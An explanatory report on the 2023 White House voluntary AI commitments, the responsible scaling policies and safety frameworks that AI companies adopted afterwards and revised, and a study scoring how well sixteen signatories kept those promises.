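# The White House voluntary AI commitments of July 2023 and the company safety frameworks that followed

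## What the companies promised the White House in 2023

Beginning in July 2023, when Congress had passed no general law on AI, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about testing, protecting and reporting on AI models. The commitments concern generative AI, which learns patterns from very large amounts of data and uses them to produce text, images or sound. Several of the same companies have since published safety frameworks, which are written policies for finding and handling severe risks from their own models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template written from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, shows the usual contents: standards for testing, safety and security measures, outside assessors, and a division of responsibility for risk. The 2023 commitments did not include a promise to write such a framework, but they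 covered several of the same elements.

President Biden announced the first round of voluntary commitments at the White House on July 21, 2023, with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the executives he referred to, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, bringing the total to sixteen (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

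### The eight commitments

The White House's July 2023 document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* gives the full wording of the promises and groups them under safety, security and trust.

Commitment 1, under safety, is to red-team new models, both inside the company and with independent experts. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful or dangerous things, so that the developer finds weaknesses before attackers do. For every major public release of a model within scope, the companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects. The first is whether the model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The second is its cyber capabilities, meaning its ability to help find and exploit software flaws, though the companies added that such capabilities also help defenders and might belong in a product.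 The other three are the model's use of tools, including any control over physical systems; its ability to copy itself, or "self-replicate"; and societal harms such as bias and discrimination.

The commitments list fairly specific subjects for testing but describe the method only vaguely. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, a commentary from that week by the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the companies had agreed on no common tests or benchmarks. Each company could therefore choose its own. The companies also did not name the outside experts. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), gave one concrete example: Google, OpenAI and some others would have their systems tested at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas the next month.

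In commitment 2 the companies agreed to work toward sharing information, with one another and with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The firm obligation is only to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, and that forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new risks. A company could keep this promise by joining a body and sharing little with it. Press accounts made the commitment sound stronger. The Washington Post's *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023), for instance, reported that the companies had committed to sharing safety data with the government and academics. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum five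 days after the White House event. Amazon and Meta joined later.

Commitment 3, under security, covers the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Think-tank researcher Tim Fist described them in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as a software file listing billions to trillions of numbers. Whoever has the file can run the model. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and run a programme for detecting insider threats. That programme had to match the protection each company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those secrets poorly had a lower standard to meet.

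None of this applies to a company that chooses to publish its weights. In the White House fact sheet of the same day, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole". He wrote that Meta had released its Llama 2 language model the week before and that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Commitment 4 is to use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems.

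The last four commitments concern trust. In commitment 5, the companies agreed to develop watermarks or records of origin so that people can recognise AI-generated images and audio. This commitment does not cover text.

Commitment 6 matters most to anyone who wants to check whether the companies kept the others. The companies promised to publish a report for each significant new model release within scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations they carried out, limitations that bear on appropriate use, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. They also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. At the ceremony, Biden described the promise as "making the results of these assessments public", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under the written commitment,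 however, the companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as it is responsible to do so, a qualification Biden left out. This limit is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be hazardous, but each company decides what is responsible to disclose. WilmerHale also observed that the companies had not settled how often they would report or in how much detail.

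Commitment 7 is to prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. Commitment 8 is to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about the technology.

### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause limits the commitments that mention particular models. In practice, these are the commitments on red-teaming, the security of model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. The clause does not limit the promises to join a forum and support research.

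In July the clause covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As examples of that frontier, the White House named the leading language models of OpenAI (GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude 2), Google (PaLM 2) and Amazon (Titan), as well as OpenAI's image model, DALL-E 2. People generally use "frontier model" for any model at or beyond the most capable level reached so far; *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes them as "the most advanced AI models ever created". The July clause was narrower, because it excluded any model that only equalled GPT-4, as Fist noted at the time, and every product already on the market.

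The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry-wide threshold with a separate one for each company. It covered models that surpassed the signing company's own "current most advanced model", and the comparison included every model the company had produced. The change made sense for the new signatories, because several had nothing close to GPT-4 and might have committed to very little under the July wording.

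Suppose a company whose best model is well short of GPT-4 releases a clearly better one that still does not reach GPT-4. The September wording commits the company to red-teaming the new model and publishing a report on it, whereas the July wording commits it to neither.

For a company already in the lead, the two versions are nearly equivalent, except that the July examples refer to models that anyone has released, while the September threshold is the best model the company has produced. Read literally, the September wording would let a company keep its strongest model in-house and release a weaker one that still beat everything on the market, without the model-specific commitments applying to the weaker model. Neither version defines "current". If it means the date of signing, the threshold stayed where it was in 2023 and most later flagship models were covered. If it means the date of each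 release, the threshold rose each time a model set a new record.

The September text was also softer in places. Companies would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would test and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. Wang and colleagues say the September text modified the commitments' scope, but that text names no companies, so it is unclear whether the original seven accepted the wider coverage. It is also unclear which version Apple signed, because the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records only that it signed "the voluntary commitments".

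### What "voluntary" meant

No statute backed the promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, points out that officials and executives negotiated them without public deliberation or legislative authorization. The agreement set no penalty for breaking the commitments and named no auditor. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted the lack of an auditor on the day of the announcement in their Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The companies were to begin "immediately" but accepted no deadlines for finishing. Commitment 6 required them to report on their models, but nothing required them to report their progress on the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the signatories' conduct, regard the lack of any monitoring mechanism as the key design flaw.

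In the July document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The September text omits that passage, but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), still called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

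In both versions, the companies "intend" the promises to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The promises therefore have no fixed end date, and a change of president does not by itself end them. But the companies stated only an intention, and the wording does not specify whether an executive order or a state law would count as "regulations", how much overlap makes the issues "substantially the same", or who decides. This gives a company some room to argue that its promises have expired.

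### Could a broken promise be illegal?

Although nobody can enforce the commitments as a contract, they may still have legal force as public statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Within days of the announcement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that companies could face action under Section 5 if they failed to honour the commitments.

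Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* went further, arguing that the FTC could enforce the pledges and probably would. Senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed the principles, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. It judges a statement by the "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting is not a complete defence. The commentary conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies some leeway, but singled out the promises to test models and to report their capabilities and limitations as ones the FTC could act on immediately.

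In a Washington Post report, an unnamed FTC official suggested that departures from the pledge might count as deceptive. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, disagreed. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, they wrote that a judge might wonder how the FTC could enforce an agreement it was not a party to, especially when it had no statutory authority over the agreement's content.

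The objection about parties seems the weaker half of their case, because a deception claim rests on what a company told consumers and does not need a contract. Fitting an AI safety pledge to the legal test is harder. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. If a signatory released a model within scope without having outsiders red-team it, the representation would be easy to find, but it is much less clear that ordinary users knew of the pledge or that it affected their decision to use the product. Kelley Drye's precedents come from privacy and advertising, where promises are more closely linked to the customer. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the FTC has separately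 told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", but the FTC was speaking of commitments to customers.

States have similar powers. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law over alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT. It is unclear whether a similar suit over a promise made at the White House would succeed.

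### How people received the commitments

Most critics in July 2023 complained that nobody could hold the companies to their promises. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said history indicated that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Some of the promises also described things the signatories were already doing. OpenAI had brought in outside red-teamers before the wide release of GPT-4, and Google had said it was working on watermarking.

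Critics also worried about who had taken part in the discussions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, told NPR that people with a financial stake should not lead the conversation. The political economist Victor Menaldo expected established firms to shape the rules to their advantage.

The administration largely conceded the criticism about enforcement. Biden insisted that the commitments were "real, and they're concrete", but said in the same speech that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but added, "we do need legislation". A senior official responded to the charge that the companies had promised only what they were already doing by telling The Washington Post that the pledge would be "pushing the envelope" and would raise standards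 across the industry. The administration argued for acting at once partly because, in Zients's view, government had moved too slowly on social media. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) drew nearly the opposite lesson, likening the voluntary approach to the Obama administration's soft touch with social media companies a decade earlier.

Ee and O'Brien raised a narrower objection that would have applied even if every signatory kept its word. The companies had promised to look for dangerous capabilities but had not said how the results would affect whether they released a model. A developer could find through red-teaming that a new system gave real help to someone building a weapon, describe the finding as fully as it thought responsible, and release the system anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

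## From promising to test to promising to act on the results

Companies that adopt a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, are trying to close the gap that Ee and O'Brien identified. An RSP is a safety framework in which a company decides beforehand what it must do if testing finds a dangerous capability. The company sets capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability, and ties each one to safeguards it must have ready before training the model further or releasing it. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

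### When a test finds a dangerous capability

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives much more help with making a biological weapon than a search engine or textbook does. Under the July 2023 commitments, the company could report the finding and still release the model or keep training it.

Anthropic published its first RSP on September 19, 2023, sixty days after the White House ceremony. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level paired a degree of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little risk because they are unreliable or not much better than a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk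 of catastrophic misuse, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. The model in the example would be at ASL-3.

Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected the danger to begin. A model that just missed triggering the warning would therefore have at most about two-thirds of that amount by the next test.

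If a test gave a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if its ASL-3 security measures were already in place. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate. If the warning proved false, Anthropic would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were ready. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

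Before Anthropic could release the model, world-class experts also had to attack it with its safeguards running, for at least dozens of hours in each subject, and fail to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. A model with dangerous knowledge could therefore still reach the public if its safeguards held. The same test applied to publishing a model's weights, and Anthropic acknowledged that such a release might be impossible to justify, because users could easily remove the safeguards. The White House commitments had let companies publish weights once they had considered the risks.

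This promise was much stronger than the one Anthropic made in July, but it was still voluntary. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

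### What Anthropic carried over from the July text

The July commitments were a precursor of the RSP in the sense that they came first. They were a precursor in a stronger sense only to the extent that the policy drew on them. The two overlap most clearly in the ASL-2 measures.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | ASL-2 measures in Anthropic's first RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Status of weights | Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property | Treat weights as core intellectual property |
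| Access to weights | Only staff whose jobs require it | Only staff whose jobs require it |
| Insider threats | A detection programme that matches the protection of the company's most valuable trade secrets | A "robust" detection programme |
| Storage | An "appropriately secure environment" | An "appropriately secure environment" |
| Public reports | A report on each significant new release within scope | A "model card" for each significant new model |
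| Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | Channels for reporting harmful outputs |

Anthropic linked the RSP's measures on model weights to the White House commitments, introducing them as "in keeping with our commitments earlier this year". It also wrote that its ASL-2 rules for releasing models "overlap substantially" with the White House commitments, which it would continue to maintain. The RSP dealt only with catastrophic risks and left bias, misinformation and privacy to Anthropic's other work, whereas the White House commitments also covered discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated images and audio.

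At ASL-3, Anthropic's policy largely stops resembling the White House commitments. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it would not deploy an ASL-3 model that showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" when expert red-teamers attacked it, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". Anthropic did not say whose commitment it meant, but it had mentioned the White House commitments one sentence earlier, and commitment 1 fits the description.

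### Where the if-then idea came from

Anthropic gave ARC Evals the main credit for the idea of an RSP. ARC Evals was the Alignment Research Center's team for testing models for dangerous abilities, and it later became the independent organisation METR. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals was developing with Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who founded the centre. In the announcement, Anthropic recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework. ARC Evals also helped to develop the tests for autonomous abilities.

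Anthropic also listed "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US as an influence, a phrase that could include the thinking behind the July commitments. But it cited the commitments by name only to explain what ASL-2 already covered, and did not credit them with the idea of pausing.

The timing also counts against the White House as the source. The RSP set numerical intervals for testing, listed tasks for measuring autonomy, and drew on advice from researchers preparing a RAND report on securing model weights. Anthropic would have struggled to produce all that from scratch in sixty days. It was presumably drafting the policy while the White House commitments were still under negotiation, so each could have influenced the other.

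On this evidence, the July commitments were a precursor only in a limited sense. Anthropic used them as a baseline and borrowed some of their wording, but the rule that a dangerous result should stop training or release came from ARC Evals. Anthropic would probably have adopted that rule without the White House.

### How the idea spread

The UK government took up the idea within weeks. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including those on "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy and said Anthropic wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar ones. The response does not mention the White House commitments, but the omission is weak evidence because the UK had asked about scaling, which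 the July text did not cover.

When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, it mentioned that it had joined other companies in making the White House commitments that July. In December it published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, built around "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards.

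Anthropic (2026) cited both documents as evidence that its RSP had encouraged competitors, saying that they appeared "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months after the RSP. The order of publication fits Anthropic's account, but all three companies were also hearing from the UK government and the same small community of safety researchers.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, combined the two lines of development. The companies included all seven original White House signatories. One part of the text lists current good practice and follows the White House list almost item by item: red-teaming inside and outside the company, sharing information, protecting unreleased weights against insiders, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on capabilities and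 limits, and researching societal risks. In the other part, which follows the approach of an RSP, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The July commitments are therefore more plausibly a direct source for the Seoul text than for Anthropic's policy, although in both cases the promise to stop came from elsewhere.

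### How Anthropic loosened the details

Anthropic revised its policy three times before rewriting it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, followed a year in which the company missed some of its own requirements. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its page of policy updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic techniques out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, because Anthropic could not predict capabilities precisely enough to guarantee it.

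Anthropic dropped or narrowed other promises in 2025. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.1 ended the commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly change the risk. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards.

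Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the central promise. Its opening still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What remains of the promise to pause

Anthropic dropped that general promise in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. In version 3.4, which followed on July 8, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

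Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
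- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under these promises, Anthropic would not have to delay in what may be the most likely case, where it is level with several competitors and at least one of them is careless. It says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover, and a clarification in April 2026 confirmed that it remains free to do so, but Anthropic would decide for itself whether to pause.

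Version 3.4 also changes what happens in the biological weapons example. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, which include automated filters, checks on trusted users and security controls. It expects these protections to keep the risk low but offers no guarantee. If they proved inadequate, version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to hold the model back, whereas version 3.4 requires this only if the model also crosses the threshold for automating research and one of the two situations applies.

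Much of the rest has become public goals and reports. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all of its bounty programme's participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

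Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the remaining risks and explains why it believes the benefits justify them. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These requirements go far beyond the public reports promised in July 2023. But for most findings of danger, Anthropic has moved back towards the approach of the White House commitments, in which a company tests, reports and then decides for itself what to do.

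### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

The remaining promises depend heavily on when a model counts as able to automate AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace, automation plausibly caused much of that, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 the company clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

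On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

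In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, the successor to ARC Evals, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

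Even if a model clearly crossed a threshold, Anthropic would be obliged to delay only if it also had clear evidence that it was ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that they were all being careful.

### The argument over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

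Anthropic adds some practical reasons. Thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot confidently claim that they are safe, but these results are not enough to show that they are dangerous. The federal government had not acted on safety as Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards that more capable models would need may be beyond any single company. RAND researchers described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

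The ambiguity is a problem for any if-then promise, but it does not explain why uncertainty should lead to a weaker one. Anthropic says it had applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases anyway. The case for a weaker promise depends more on the competitive argument, and in 2023 Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite position. Under its first RSP, staff were to ignore other companies' language models when measuring how much risk a model added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under version 3.4, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, if it discloses this reasoning and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

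The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research. Anthropic presents changing the policy before reaching the higher levels as a virtue. A critic could reply that a promise to stop is worth little if the company can rewrite it when it gets close to having to stop.

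Some critics reject the wider strategy. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to win staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that such a company also draws others into a race towards superintelligence, which is not worth doing if the safety standard at the top is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that this works to some extent, but thinks the leader has more influence.

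In his essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait.

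Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants lawmakers to consider. Amodei has also asked lawmakers to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. Anthropic made much the same promise for its own models in 2023.

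## Whether the companies kept their promises

Readers asking whether the signatories kept the July 2023 commitments may want to know whether a company did what it promised, whether it published evidence of doing so, or whether the promise changed its behavior. The answers can differ. A company that limits access to its model weights but never mentions it has kept a promise without giving outsiders any way to know. A company that was red-teaming its models before it signed, and publishes the results, has kept a promise and shown it, but the promise may not have changed its behavior.

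The most systematic assessment, by Wang and colleagues, measures published evidence. Journalists and outside researchers have raised specific cases that relate more directly to what the companies did, but these cases are usually less well documented.

### How the researchers scored sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators, and the one on public reports became seven. Applying the 30 indicators to sixteen signatories produced 480 scores.

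A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and company policies, and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score through what it published. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so disagreement on a quarter of the scores is considerable. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

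OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The individual scores average 53.3%, although the abstract of the published paper gives 54%.

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every listed risk |
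| 2. Sharing information | 53% | Every company had joined a suitable forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| 3. Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| 5. Watermarking | 92% | Half the companies scored full marks by default |
| 6. Public reports | 64% | Every company reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations that met the standard |
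| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |

Wang and colleagues report two average scores for weight security, 22.9% and 17%, because they treat Palantir in two ways. In their full table, they give Palantir full marks by default, since to their knowledge it does not develop frontier models, and the average is 22.9%. Elsewhere they count it among the eleven companies that scored zero, which lowers the average to 17%. The lower figure is consistent with their statement that no company scored full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7%.

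The scores on sharing information show that some of the promises required little. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models by agreement with companies. The researchers found no evidence that members used the consortium to share sensitive information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the separate point for sharing with the government because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

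### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate document, whether the company had broken its promise or had said nothing about it. But only commitment 6, on public reports, required the companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have kept its other promises without leaving public evidence, and that it may have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a full account of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The 17% score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that the companies protect their weights badly.

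A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise concerns bounties, which work only if outsiders know about them. The researchers call the low scores for bounties "especially surprising" for this reason. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who argued that company policies discourage outside testing by making researchers fear legal action.

The companies promised to publish reports, so a missing report can itself be a broken promise. By the researchers' standard, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. But the July wording exempted any model no more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company that said little about a weaker flagship may not have promised a report on it.

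Wang and colleagues answer the objection about silence by arguing that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were prominent and public and the companies had declared their support for transparency. They add that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that others could reveal more without putting their weights at risk. This is a good argument for rating companies on openness, but a low score does not by itself show that a company broke its promises.

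Some companies published relevant material and still scored zero. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but lost the point because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Anthropic lost the point on limiting access to model weights because, according to Wang and colleagues, its responsible scaling policy did not say that its access controls applied specifically to weights. That seems harsh, since the first version of the policy reserved access to weights for staff whose jobs required it. The researchers accepted the same policy as evidence that Anthropic had a programme against insider threats.

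Other scores look generous because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores for watermarking are the least informative because the researchers gave all four points to eight signatories, including Anthropic and Cohere, that made no models producing audio or images. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's overall score would fall from 80% to 77%, level with Google's, and Cohere's from 43% to 35%. Palantir got half of its 14 points by default. The companies that did make such models still averaged about 84% on watermarking, higher than for any other commitment.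 Apple, however, scored zero because it had given no evidence of labeling AI-generated images, though it had said it intended to.

### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had an average score of 74.4%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%, and each scored lower than every Forum member. Wang and colleagues also found that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September.

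The gap between the July signers and later signers is largely the same as the gap between Frontier Model Forum members and other companies, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September signers, so signing early does not seem to have made much difference on its own.

It is less clear whether the Forum itself raised its members' scores. Members earned two points on information sharing just for belonging, but this explains less than seven percentage points of the roughly 34-point gap between them and the other signatories. The Forum has also published technical reports, partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But its members include the largest developers of general-purpose models, which had more to report and more staff to report it. Some of the other signatories largely do not develop models,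 and the researchers concede that parts of the commitments made little sense for them. The gap therefore probably reflects the kinds of companies that joined more than the effect of joining.

### Alleged breaches

In July 2024, a year after the White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Outside researchers commented on the answers, but the answers were again the companies' own descriptions of their conduct.

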